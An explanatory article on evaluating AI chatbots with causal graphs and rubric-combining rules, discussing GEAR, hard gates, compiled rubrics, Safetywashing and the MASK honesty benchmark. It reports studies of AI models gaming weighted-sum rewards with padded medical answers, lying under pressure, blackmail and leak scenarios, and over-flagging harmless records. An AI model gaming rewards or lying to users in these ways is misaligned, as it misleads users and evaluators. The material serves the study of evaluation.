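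An evaluator could use the same design to test a graph of T, U and S at the level of the model, by steering one criterion at a time and measuring all three. They would probably need to average over many questions, because Pan and colleagues found that estimates of the causal effect for single questions were too noisy to use.

### After a failed test

When the scores contradict the pharmacists' chain, there are at least three possible explanations besides the obvious one, which is that the graph is missing an arrow from T to S. The easiest of these alternatives to check is a problem with the judge.

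Random errors in the helpfulness scores can make a correct chain fail the test, because holding an inaccurate score fixed doesn't fully hold helpfulness fixed. If a share k of the variance in those scores reflects real differences in helpfulness, the expected correlation between the scores for T and S is 0.30 / k. Random errors alone would explain the observed 0.45 only if k were about 0.67. The evaluator can estimate k by having the judge score helpfulness a second time. If the two sets of scores correlate at 0.9, random errors raise the expected correlation only to about 0.33, so they can't fully explain the observed value. A halo effect still could, and scoring T and S with different judges would help to reveal it.

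The definition of helpfulness may also be too coarse. If U scores one unnecessary tablet and a month of full doses as equally unsound decisions, honesty can still be related to harm among responses with the same U. Scoring the decision in finer steps should then weaken that relation.

A third possibility is a hidden common cause, such as how obscure a medicine is. Answers about obscure medicines may be less accurate and also more dangerous for reasons unrelated to accuracy. The evaluator can record how obscure each medicine is and repeat the test among questions about similarly obscure medicines.

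If the relation still holds after these checks, a direct arrow becomes more plausible, but an unknown common cause would fit the same scores. An edit can distinguish the two. If there is a direct arrow and no hidden cause, raising honesty by one standard deviation should raise harmlessness by 0.45. If a hidden cause of T and S explains the failure instead, the only effect runs through U, and harmlessness should rise by about 0.22.

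When a test on a small sample finds no relation between two variables, it gives evaluators only weak support for removing an arrow. *Why do you take that route?* (2019), a study of route choice in traffic, tested whether drivers' main concern when stuck in traffic was related to their choice of route once traffic was held fixed. It found no relation, so the researchers deleted an arrow. But the original graph was consistent with this result, because an arrow allows for a zero effect. Leaving the arrow out is the stronger assumption.

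### Why a repaired graph needs new data

It is natural to repair a graph and test it again, as *Continuous Integration and Software Quality* (2023) does. The researchers drew a graph from published work on software development, tested its predictions, and changed it where the data did not match them. For example, if a dataset showed an unexpected relation between the variables "age" and "communication", they would propose an arrow from age to communication. They then tested the revised graph and called it "data-validated".

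If the second test uses the same data as the first, a pass means very little. Suppose an evaluator tests ten separate predictions of a correct graph, each at the 5% significance level. Chance alone will produce at least one failure in about 40% of samples (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If the evaluator adds an arrow after each failure and tests again, the graph will eventually pass whether or not it was correct to begin with, because every new arrow removes a prediction. In the worst case, the process ends with an arrow between every pair of nodes and no predictions left to test.

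The same problem affects graphs that an algorithm builds from scores. Eulig and colleagues point out that evidence for such a graph can come only from independencies that the algorithm did not use and that don't follow from the ones it used.

As a simple precaution, the evaluator can split the responses into two halves before looking at them. The evaluator uses one half to find failures and repair the graph, then tests the repaired graph once on the other half. All answers to the same question should go in the same half, because they are likely to share mistakes. Testing each of ten predictions at a stricter significance level of 0.5% keeps the chance of any false alarm at about 5%.

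The new arrow needs a separate check because it implies no independence that the second half of the data could contradict. The evaluator can check whether the correlation that prompted the arrow also appears in the second half. If the partial correlation between T and S was 0.22 in the first half and is close to zero in the second, the arrow was probably a response to chance. If it is about 0.22 again, chance is an unlikely explanation, but a halo effect or a hidden cause is still possible, since either would affect both halves. Ruling those out requires different judges or edited responses.

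## Combining criterion scores when one depends on another

After scoring a response on several criteria, an evaluator often needs to combine the scores into a single number, for example to choose between two versions of a chatbot or to reward a model during training. The rule for combining the scores can also use a graph. The arrows in this graph represent licensing relations, which determine when credit or a penalty counts. They need not match any causal effect.

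Rules like this predate the current interest in rubrics. The Davidsonian Scene Graph, a 2023 method for checking AI-generated images against their descriptions, turns each description into yes-or-no questions and links each question to the ones it presupposes. If the picture has no motorcycle in it, an answer about the motorcycle's colour gets no credit. PaperBench, a 2025 test of whether AI agents can replicate research papers, divides each replication into a hierarchy of graded subtasks. Lv and colleagues note that such hierarchies organise the grading but don't specify how dependencies between criteria should affect a training reward.

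Four kinds of rule are now in use:

| Rule | If a required criterion fails |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | The response loses that criterion's points and keeps all the others |
| Hard gate | The response loses all the credit that depends on the criterion, or its whole score |
| Decision tree | The evaluation follows a different branch, which may end in a low score |
| Soft discounting | The credit that depends on the criterion shrinks |

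### Weighted sums

A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. Evaluators usually divide the total by the sum of the positive weights, so that a perfect response scores 1. The drawback is that a response can make up for any failure by doing well elsewhere. If correct advice about an emergency is worth 5 points and five minor reminders are worth 1 point each, a response with all the reminders and the wrong advice scores the same as one with the right advice and no reminders.

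Models can learn to exploit this. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on medical questions with a weighted sum as the reward. It then measured how well the model's answers covered detailed criteria for each question, and how appropriate they were according to physician-written criteria kept out of the training. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the answer should not bury the referral to a doctor in a long text.

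The researchers detected the incentive before training by editing the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, whereas deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

They then put the same criteria, word for word, into groups that earned credit only if the answer met every criterion in the group. Suppose a model gives the right emergency advice 20% of the time and independently reminds the user to drink water 50% of the time, with 5 points for each. Under a weighted sum, always including the reminder adds 2.5 points to the expected reward. If the two criteria form a group worth 10 points, always including the reminder adds only 1 point, because it earns nothing in the 80% of answers with the wrong advice.

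| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| Rewritten groups, all-or-nothing | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while shortening the answers recovered almost none. Partial credit did about as well as all-or-nothing credit, so the experiment is evidence against adding up separate criteria but doesn't favor strict gates over partial credit. No version came close to the untrained model's appropriateness, although that model met fewer of the detailed criteria. A language model scored both measures, and clinicians might have scored them differently.

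A criterion's weight can also misrepresent its influence on the total score. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define a criterion's "reward gain" as the difference between a judge's average score for responses that meet it and its average score for those that don't. The criterion's real influence on the total is its weight multiplied by this gain. Suppose a judge's honesty scores average 0.9 for honest answers and 0.1 for dishonest ones, while its harmlessness scores average 0.6 for harmless answers and 0.4 for harmful ones. With equal weights, honesty has four times as much influence on the total as harmlessness.

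Fan and colleagues tried rescaling the scores so that every criterion had the same gain. They used the correct labels, which an evaluator would rarely have, but the rankings still got worse in five of six comparisons with one judge model. In one comparison, the share of response groups ranked in the correct order fell from 75.30% to 70.26%. This happened partly because rescaling enlarges the judge's errors. In the example, equalising the gains at 1 would multiply every error in the harmlessness scores by five. Fan and colleagues had more success when they capped how much any one criterion could contribute to the difference between two responses.

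### Hard gates

A hard gate makes some criteria compulsory. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that carry out banking tasks, uses the formula

score = G × Σ wᵢvᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i and vᵢ is 1 if the agent meets it and 0 otherwise. G is 1 if the agent meets every mandatory requirement and 0 if it misses any of them. An agent that earns 19 of 20 points therefore scores 0 if the missing point was for a mandatory requirement. The sums cover only the criteria that apply to the attempt, so an irrelevant criterion neither earns nor costs anything.

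Gates make sense when one failure ruins everything else. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), another benchmark for AI agents, one task is to program a machine tool. If the tool would collide with something or gouge the part, the score is 0, however closely the simulated part matches the target shape. If the program passes that check, the score is

0.70 × (share of the surface within 0.3 mm) + 0.30 × (share within 2.0 mm)

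These two criteria overlap by definition, because any point within 0.3 mm of the target is also within 2.0 mm. The overlap is harmless here because a close match gets full credit and a rough one gets 30%, which is a reasonable scale of partial credit.

Judges' mistakes do more harm with gates than with sums. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of good answers on each of four mandatory criteria, and the errors are independent, about 19% of good answers will score 0. The choice of threshold can also make a gate penalize the better response. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if at least two score below 1. A response with scores of 1 and 0.5 on its two essential criteria passes, but one with 0.95 on both gets 0. This matters little if judges can give only 0, 0.5 or 1.

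### Decision trees

In a decision tree, each verdict determines the next question or ends the evaluation with a fixed score. DeepEval's *DAG (Deep Acyclic Graph)* describes a metric of this kind in a software toolkit for testing language models. A tree for the ibuprofen question might look like this:

1. Is the claim about the interaction true? If not, the score is 0.
2. Does the answer suggest asking a pharmacist? If not, the score is 6.
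3. Is the answer concise? If not, the score is 8. If so, it is 10.

The evaluator chooses every possible total directly, so doesn't need weights. Anyone who wants to know why an answer scored 6 can retrace the path. But a language model still answers the questions, so the verdicts can vary between runs, as DeepEval warns. A tree also discards information about confidence. In one of the toolkit's modes, the Jev classifier estimates the probability of "yes", and the evaluation takes the "yes" branch whether that probability is 0.51 or 0.99.

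Stopping early also leaves gaps in the data. Under the tree above, the judge never checks whether an answer with a false claim recommends a pharmacist, so the evaluator couldn't later test how honesty and caution are related. It is safer to have the judge score every criterion first and then apply the tree to the scores.

### Soft discounting with GEAR

Lv and colleagues' method from June 2026, GEAR (Graphical Event Aggregation for Rubric rewards), is a compromise between a weighted sum and a hard gate. A language model builds the graph from the question and the rubric before it sees any response. It first gives each criterion a role, such as core requirement or penalty. It then looks at pairs whose roles could fit together and decides whether the first criterion, the parent, licenses the second, the child. Each type of link has a retention factor, λ, which is the share of the child's value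 that remains if the parent certainly fails:

| Link | λ | Parent | Child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak prerequisite | 0.6 | Suggests that the pain is a muscle strain | Adds that warm compresses may help |
| Strong prerequisite | 0.2 | Explains that a potassium level is normal | Concludes that low potassium is an unlikely cause |
| Activation | 0 | Mentions that the patient is pregnant | Recommends a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy |

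The examples come from the instructions to the model that builds the graph. The last child is a penalty, so its value is the probability that the response contains the fault.

For each criterion i, a judge estimates the probability pᵢ that the response fits the description. GEAR then works through the graph from parents to children and calculates an adjusted value:

qᵢ = pᵢ × Π [qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)λⱼᵢ]

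The product covers all the parents j of criterion i, so a criterion without parents keeps its original value. A parent's bracket equals 1 if the parent is certainly met and λ if it certainly fails. The final score is a weighted sum of the adjusted values, divided by the sum of the positive weights.

Suppose somebody asks the chatbot how ibuprofen relieves pain. The answer discusses a study in detail, but the study gives little support to its main claim. The answer also lacks a caveat that would matter if it gave clinical advice, which it hardly does. The illustrative numbers are:

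| Criterion | Weight | Judge's probability | Parent | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding: sources support the main claim | 5 | 0.3 | None | 0.3 |
| Evidence use: explains the evidence well | 3 | 0.9 | Grounding (strong prerequisite) | 0.396 |
| Gives clinical advice | 0 | 0.2 | None | 0.2 |
| Missing caveat | −4 | 0.8 | Gives clinical advice (activation) | 0.16 |

The flat score, which is the ordinary weighted sum, is

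(5 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.8) / 8 = 0.125

GEAR adjusts two of the values:

- Evidence use: 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.396
- Missing caveat: 0.8 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0) = 0.16

Its score is then

(5 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.396 − 4 × 0.16) / 8 = 0.256

The score rises because GEAR reduces the credit for evidence use by about 1.5 points but reduces the penalty by about 2.6. A hard gate that ignored any child whose parent was below 0.5 would drop both the credit and the penalty, giving 1.5 / 8, or about 0.19.

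Discounting one criterion also lowers the scores of criteria that depend on it. Suppose another criterion, drawing a sensible conclusion, has a probability of 0.8, and evidence use is a weak prerequisite for it. The conclusion criterion's adjusted value is 0.8 × (0.396 + 0.604 × 0.6), or 0.61. It would have been 0.77 if evidence use had stayed at its original 0.9.

The adjusted score of 0.396 is how much credit for evidence use counts, not a better estimate of how well the answer uses evidence. Lv and colleagues say that their graph does not model how the scores arise. An evaluator should test a causal graph on the judge's original scores, because the adjustment rule can by itself make two criteria look related. If every answer scored 0.9 for evidence use, the adjusted score would still be 0.9 for answers with perfect grounding but 0.18 for those with none.

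### Penalties that disappear

Discounting penalties can be dangerous, as the pregnancy example shows. Suppose a response overlooks the patient's pregnancy and recommends an unsafe drug. The judge assigns a probability of 0.05 to "mentions that the patient is pregnant" and 0.95 to the unsafe recommendation, which has a weight of −8. The adjusted value of the penalty is 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05, so the response loses only 0.4 points when it should lose 7.6. A response that mentioned the pregnancy and recommended the same drug would receive nearly the full penalty.

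The penalty should depend on whether the patient is pregnant, which is a fact about the question that no response can change. More generally, making a penalty depend on a parent criterion that describes the response is risky, unless the fault is harmless when that criterion isn't met. "Gives clinical advice" is a better parent, since a missing caveat matters less in an answer that gives no advice.

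Criteria that don't apply can also distort averages. GEAR keeps their positive weights in the denominator, whereas *Bank-World* leaves them out. If a rubric has 5 points for correctness and 3 for advice that applies only in pregnancy, an answer about a patient who isn't pregnant can score at most 5/8 under GEAR. This doesn't affect the ranking of answers to the same question, but an evaluator who averages GEAR scores across questions should correct for it.

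### Does GEAR improve training?

Lv and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with different rules for combining the same judge's scores. A larger judge then scored the trained models' answers to new questions. On 500 held-out conversations from HealthBench, Qwen's results were:

| Rule used in training | Score |
|---|---|
| Flat weighted sum | 56.7 |
| Hard gates | 54.6 |
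| GEAR with randomly rearranged links | 55.8 |
| GEAR with the same retention factor for every link | 60.4 |
| GEAR | 62.9 |

The random graph did slightly worse than no graph, so GEAR's gain doesn't come simply from discounting some criteria. Llama improved by a similar amount, from 54.1 to 62.5. Across medicine, writing and law, GEAR raised the average score by 6.2 points for Qwen and 7.3 for Llama, each averaged over three training runs.

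GEAR's advantage remained when the researchers used HealthBench's official scoring method with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The two models averaged 61.5 when trained with GEAR and 55.2 when trained with the flat sum. This is surprising because HealthBench's official score is itself a weighted sum, so training on a flat sum should have suited it better. One possible explanation is that the small judge used in training often makes mistakes, and GEAR reduces the effect of some of them.

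The poor result for hard gates could have a similar cause. Lv and colleagues also tried raising the retention factors to the fourth power, which leaves 0.13 for a weak prerequisite and almost nothing for a strong one. Qwen then averaged 68.0 across the three fields, compared with 72.6 for standard GEAR, 66.4 for the flat sum and 64.0 for hard gates. Even with these severe discounts, using the judge's probabilities worked better than turning them into yes-or-no decisions.

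A simpler method achieved about half the gain. The researchers wrote the conditions into the criteria, for example by changing "uses evidence well" to something like "uses evidence well to support a grounded claim", and kept the flat sum. Averaged over both models, the score rose from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR. An evaluator without time to build a graph could start with this method, although the reworded criteria would overlap by definition and be less suitable for a causal graph.

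### Links and lost credit

Two people checked 180 of GEAR's links and judged 91.7% valid. Of the valid links, 87.3% had the right type. The average HealthBench rubric has about 11 links, so at these rates it would contain roughly one that doesn't belong and another with the wrong type. Nobody measured how many links were missing. A missing link leaves the flat sum's problem uncorrected for that pair of criteria, so it is harder to notice than a wrong discount, but it could be just as common.

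GEAR can also withhold credit that a response deserves. Lv and colleagues measured how much of a child's value GEAR and hard gates preserved when the response met both the child and its parent. In an automatic test, which counted a criterion as met if the judge's probability was at least 0.5, GEAR preserved 0.27 of the value and hard gates preserved 0.19. In a set of 300 cases with human labels, GEAR preserved 0.648 and hard gates 0.231.

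The paper doesn't explain the gap between 0.27 and 0.648, but the formula narrows down the possible causes. If a child has only one parent, and that parent has none of its own, the child keeps at least half of its value whenever the parent's probability is 0.5 or more. Such pairs can't produce an average of 0.27, so much of the loss must come from children with another failing parent or from parents that GEAR had already discounted.

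The automatic test checks one link at a time, so it can count these cases as satisfied. Suppose evidence use has two strong prerequisites, grounding at 0.9 and relevance at 0.1. GEAR keeps 0.92 × 0.28, or 0.26, of the evidence-use score. That is a sensible discount for irrelevant evidence, but the test would record it as lost credit on the link from grounding. If the people who labelled the 300 cases left out responses like this, the preserved share would be higher. This is a guess, and the human-labelled cases may differ in other ways. Even the higher figure means GEAR removed about a third of the credit responses deserved.

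It is also unclear how much GEAR would help today's strongest models. The two main models have 7 and 8 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. A single run with a 30-billion-parameter model produced a similar gain on HealthBench, from 58.4 to 65.1, but one run doesn't show how much the result varies. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, people preferred GEAR's in 72.9% of the cases where they had a preference. Lv and colleagues caution that this measures how well the answers seemed to fit the rubric, not whether experts would find them correct.

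### Compiling a rubric into a program

Some scoring rules are more complicated than a discount. A rubric might average accuracy and completeness, then limit the result to 2 out of 5 if the answer is unsafe. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues proposed *Graph-Structured Rubrics*, which turns such instructions into a small program in three steps:

1. **Compile.** A language model reads the rubric and the task, but no responses, and writes the program as a graph. Some nodes ask for judgements on criteria. Others convert scores, combine them, or apply caps and vetoes. Ordinary software checks that the graph has no loops and that each node receives the right kind of input. If the check fails, the model tries to repair the graph.
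2. **Execute.** A judge scores each criterion separately, and the program carries out the calculations in a fixed order.
3. **Readout.** A fixed rule converts the result into a whole-number score or a preference between two responses.

The order of the calculations can change the score. If an unsafe answer scores 4 for accuracy and 5 for completeness, averaging first and then capping the result gives 2. Capping the accuracy score first and then averaging gives 3.5. A judge that receives the whole rubric in a prompt might do either, whereas a compiled program applies the same order every time. The program also records each step, so the evaluator can repeat the calculation without running the judge again.

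Chen and colleagues compared the programs' scores with reference scores from 1 to 5. The table shows how often they matched exactly:

| Dataset | Best existing method | Weighted sum of the same judgements | Graph-Structured Rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback–TruthfulQA | 44.61% | 44.26% | 50.05% |
| HelpSteer2 | 38.97% | 40.49% | 43.75% |
| SummEval Relevance | 32.70% | 32.96% | 33.32% |
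| BiGGen | 43.52% | 41.91% | 44.51% |

The comparison with the weighted sum is the most useful because both columns start from the same judgements. The difference must come from the calculation or the readout, but the experiment doesn't separate the two. On HelpSteer2, the program matched the reference score more often than the weighted sum did, but its correlation with the reference scores was slightly lower (0.514 vs. 0.521). The readout may therefore have improved the boundaries between whole-number scores without ordering the responses any better. The weighted sum also came within one point of the reference more often on HelpSteer2 and BiGGen.

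The advantage also depends on the judge. With GLM-4.7 as the judge on HelpSteer2, the programs matched 36.10% of the reference scores, compared with 37.14% for the best existing method. In tests that required choosing the better of two responses, the programs led the next best method by less than one percentage point.

The software check doesn't test whether a program matches what the rubric's writer meant. A program that capped the wrong score would pass as long as its parts fitted together, and nobody reviewed the programs before use in these experiments. The researchers also compiled the rubric again for each example, so the same rubric could produce different programs. An evaluator comparing two chatbots should compile each rubric once, read the resulting program and use it for both.

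GEAR and Graph-Structured Rubrics both complete the graph before anyone sees a response. In GEAR, an arrow means that one criterion licenses another, while in Graph-Structured Rubrics it means that a result goes into a calculation. GEAR's rule is narrower because it cannot express alternatives, such as an answer that must either describe the interaction or tell the person to ask a pharmacist first. A compiled program could handle this by taking the higher of the two scores, if its set of operations allows that. However, GEAR has evidence from training experiments, whereas Graph-Structured Rubrics was tested for agreement with reference scores and preferences. Neither study compares the two methods directly.

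### When a causal graph gives different advice

Licensing and causal arrows between the same two criteria can point in opposite directions. If points for brevity count only when the answer is correct, the scoring graph has a licensing arrow from correctness to brevity. The causal arrow may run from brevity to correctness, because a model that has to write less leaves out important exceptions. A developer who looked only at the scoring graph might shorten correct answers to collect the brevity points, and make some of them wrong.

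Predicting the result of an edit can require both graphs. In the GEAR example, suppose an editor finds a source that fully supports the main claim, raising grounding from 0.3 to 1. If the judge's other probabilities stay the same, the score rises from 0.256 to 0.88. But the new source may leave less to explain in the answer, and evidence use might fall from 0.9 to 0.6, which would make the score 0.77. The editor needs the causal graph to predict the change in evidence use, and the scoring rule to convert the new values into a total.

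The two graphs can also imply different choices about whether to discount at all. Suppose a judge reads the false claim about ibuprofen and scores the answer 0.1 for honesty, 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness. With equal weights, the flat score is 0.20. If honesty is a strong prerequisite for the other two criteria, GEAR multiplies both by 0.28, and the score falls to 0.08. The judge had already lowered helpfulness and harmlessness because of the false claim, so the discount counts the same mistake again. If honesty matters only for its effects on the reader, the causal graph is a reason to remove honesty's separate weight and leave the other two scores unchanged.

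The discount is more useful when the judge misses the connection. If the judge gave the same answer 0.9 for harmlessness because of its careful tone, a link from honesty would remove most of that undeserved credit. To find out which case applies, an evaluator can correct the false claims in a sample of answers and have the judge score harmlessness again. If the judge's harmlessness scores rise about as much as the risk to readers falls, its scores already reflect the claims and the scoring rule doesn't need the link.

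## Using the graph to design an evaluation

A variable's position in the causal graph determines how a test should treat it, so evaluators can use the graph before they have any scores. Suppose the developer of the medical chatbot has trained a new version that makes fewer false claims, and wants to know whether it is safer and, if so, whether making fewer false claims is the reason.

### What to score, hold fixed and vary

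With the pharmacists' definitions, in which helpfulness (U) is the soundness of the reader's decision, a test plan might look like this:

| Variable | Place in the graph | Treatment in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness (S) | Outcome | Score it |
| Honesty (T) | Suspected cause | Vary it by editing, and score it to check that the edit worked |
| Reader's decision (U) | Mediator | Score it, but let it change |
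| Kind of question | Common cause | Ask both versions the same questions |
| Length, tone, extra advice | Other causes of harmlessness | Hold them fixed |
| User rating | Common effect | Don't filter responses by it or adjust for it |

An evaluator can score a criterion without counting it in the total. For example, even if honesty has no weight of its own, its score helps to explain a change in harmlessness.

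Evaluators should remove overlap between criteria. If a rubric counts false claims under honesty and two other criteria, the evaluator can count them only under honesty.

The choice of measure also matters. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge whether records of AI agents' actions are unsafe. Its main score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. A model that called every record unsafe would score 0.69. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower than that, even though those five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

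A pass rate can also hide how serious the failures are. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, found that 79% score safety only as pass or fail. Two chatbots that each fail five questions in 100 would look equally safe, even if one recommends useless remedies and the other dangerous doses. The review recommends multiplying the severity of a harm by its likelihood.

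### Capability as a common cause

Capability can affect all three criteria, so it can make them correlate across models. Suppose that, across 20 models, capability correlates at 0.8 with honesty and 0.7 with harmlessness, and nothing else connects the two criteria. Honesty and harmlessness will then correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely safety benchmarks follow capability. They standardised models' scores on 12 capability tests and extracted the first principal component, which is the weighted combination on which the models differ most. For chat models, it accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then correlated each model's value on this component with its safety scores, where higher means safer:

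| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes | 62.1% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

Ren and colleagues compare these figures with the average correlation between two capability tests, 67.5%. That comparison is slightly unfair, because a test usually correlates more strongly with a combination of tests than with a single one. If the component explains 71% of the variation, a typical capability test correlates with it at about 84%. The correlations for ETHICS and TruthfulQA are still close to 84%, but the one for Chatbot Arena isn't.

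Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting gains in capability as progress in safety. To make this harder, they recommend reporting each new safety benchmark's correlation with capability.

A benchmark can correlate highly with capability and still measure safety. If knowing more pharmacology makes a chatbot's answers less dangerous, scores on a valid test of harmlessness should rise with capability. Whether to adjust for capability depends on the question. A hospital choosing the safest of several chatbots shouldn't adjust, because its patients benefit from capability too. A developer who claims that a new training method improves safety should compare it with ordinary training of the same model, in case any extra training would have helped.

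Later results conflict on whether more capable models are safer. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that plan long computer tasks, more capable models were generally safer. *PropensityBench* (2025) found only a weak relation between general capability and a model's propensity for unsafe behaviour. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites several benchmarks on which more capable models misbehaved more or were easier to attack.

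In a single study, Wang and colleagues found that capability correlated differently with different criteria. They measured capability with two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA. Among about 20 models from 2024–25, capability correlated at +0.60 with success in customer-service tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and +0.08 with resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). With about 40 models, the last two correlations were −0.16 and +0.34, although chance could explain both changes. Capability therefore needs a separate arrow to each safety criterion, and an evaluator shouldn't assume that all the arrows have the same sign.

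Capability can also affect a score without affecting the criterion. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so it counts a failed attempt as safe. The small Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score, 0.89, of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared across three benchmarks. The model also wrongly labelled 96% of R-Judge's harmless records as unsafe. Its high AgentHarm score may reflect caution, incompetence or both.

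Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, suggests a more careful structure in which a model's size affects its capabilities, and its capabilities affect its scores. Statistical models that leave out size tend to extract a "capability" that mostly measures size. The component in *Safetywashing* may have this problem, since TruthfulQA's correlation with training compute (83.1%) was about the same as its correlation with capability.

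Comparisons between models also need more models than evaluators often have. In an early sample of seven, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm safety and R-Judge specificity, the share of harmless records that a model recognises as harmless. This suggested a trade-off between refusing harmful tasks and recognising harmless behaviour, but with 18 models the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven from those 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. A developer with seven chatbots would probably learn more by editing their answers than by correlating their scores.

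### Separating honesty from accuracy

If TruthfulQA mostly measures knowledge, evaluators need another way to measure honesty. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, compare what a model says under pressure with what it says otherwise. For each factual claim, the procedure is:

1. Give the model a reason to lie. For example, its instructions might tell it to protect a company's reputation.
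2. Ask about the same fact several times in a neutral setting. Consistent answers count as the model's belief.
3. Have a language-model judge extract the position taken in each answer.
4. Compare the answer under pressure with the belief to measure honesty, and the belief with the facts to measure accuracy.

For the question whether ibuprofen interacts with a blood-pressure tablet, where the correct answer is yes, there are four possible results:

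| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | Accurate | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | No |
| No | No | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |

In the last row, the model tells the truth by accident. The answers in the middle two rows are equally dangerous for the reader but need different remedies. Teaching the model pharmacology could fix a false belief, but a model that already knows about the interaction needs training to resist pressure. T has so far covered both accuracy and sincerity, so an evaluator who wants to choose between these remedies should split T into two variables.

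In the original tests of ten leading models, the share of lies ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, training compute correlated positively with accuracy (+87.3%) and negatively with honesty (−59.9%). The automatic verdicts agreed with human labels in 86.4% of 150 checked examples.

The usual honesty score is the share of cases in which the model doesn't lie, so evasive answers and unclear beliefs raise it. This could create part of the negative correlation with compute, because larger models tend to have clearer beliefs. Suppose a small model has no clear belief in 40% of cases and a large one in 10%, and each lies in half of the remaining cases. The small model scores 70% and the large one 55%, even though they lie equally often when they have a clear belief. This effect probably doesn't explain the whole correlation, since other versions of the score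 also correlate negatively with compute, though slightly less strongly.

Scores have risen considerably since then. The current leaderboard, Scale Labs' *MASK*, uses 500 unpublished examples, and scores range from about 42% to 96%. Claude Sonnet 4 scores 95% with extended thinking, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 72% without it. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of results from Anthropic, gives 95.4% for the 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. Evasions and unclear beliefs make up roughly 25% to 35% of cases on the leaderboard, so a model that scores 95% could be stating its belief in only 60% to 70% of cases.

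Scoring only the cases with a clear belief removes part of this problem. On this normalised measure, *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and around 45% for Code World Model and the other models it compares.

It is less clear whether capability still predicts dishonesty. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of one researcher's project, reports that two of seven newer models were much more honest than their training compute would suggest, while several others followed the old trend. The preview gives no figures, so it is only weak evidence that newer models differ in this way.

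Intervening on a single model gives better evidence about cause and effect, because the model's size and training stay the same. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), changing the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B raised its honesty score from 53.6% to as much as 81.2%. A model's MASK score can therefore change without a change in its size.

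MASK checks only one claim per answer. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that models often lie about something else in the same answer, so the benchmark undercounts deception. The undercount matters less when comparing models than when deciding whether a particular answer is honest.

### A paired test for the ibuprofen answer

As in the earlier editing experiment, an editor corrects the false claim in one answer to each of many questions about drug interactions. The same judge then scores the original and corrected versions for helpfulness and harmlessness in separate requests, without being told which is which. For each criterion, the average difference between the two versions' scores estimates the effect of the edit.

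Pairing reduces the number of answers needed because both versions share the same question and most of the same text. Suppose harmlessness scores run from 0 to 1 with a standard deviation (σ) of 0.25, and the developer wants to detect an average change (δ) of 0.05. If the two versions' scores have a correlation (r) of 0.6, the number of pairs needed for 80% power at the 5% significance level is

n = 7.85 × 2σ²(1 − r) / δ² = 7.85 × 2 × 0.0625 × 0.4 / 0.0025 ≈ 157

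The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. If the developer compared unrelated answers instead of pairs, the factor 1 − r would drop out, and the test would need about 392 scored texts in each group, or 785 in total. The paired test needs 314.

The correlation is a guess until the developer runs a small pilot. A correlation of only 0.3 would require 275 pairs, while 0.9 would require about 40. Testing helpfulness and harmlessness separately, each at the 2.5% level to limit false alarms, would raise the number of pairs from 157 to about 190.

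Several answers to the same question provide less information than the same number of answers to different questions. If the developer used four answers per question, and the changes for the same question correlated at 0.3, the required number of pairs would rise by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9, from 157 to about 298.

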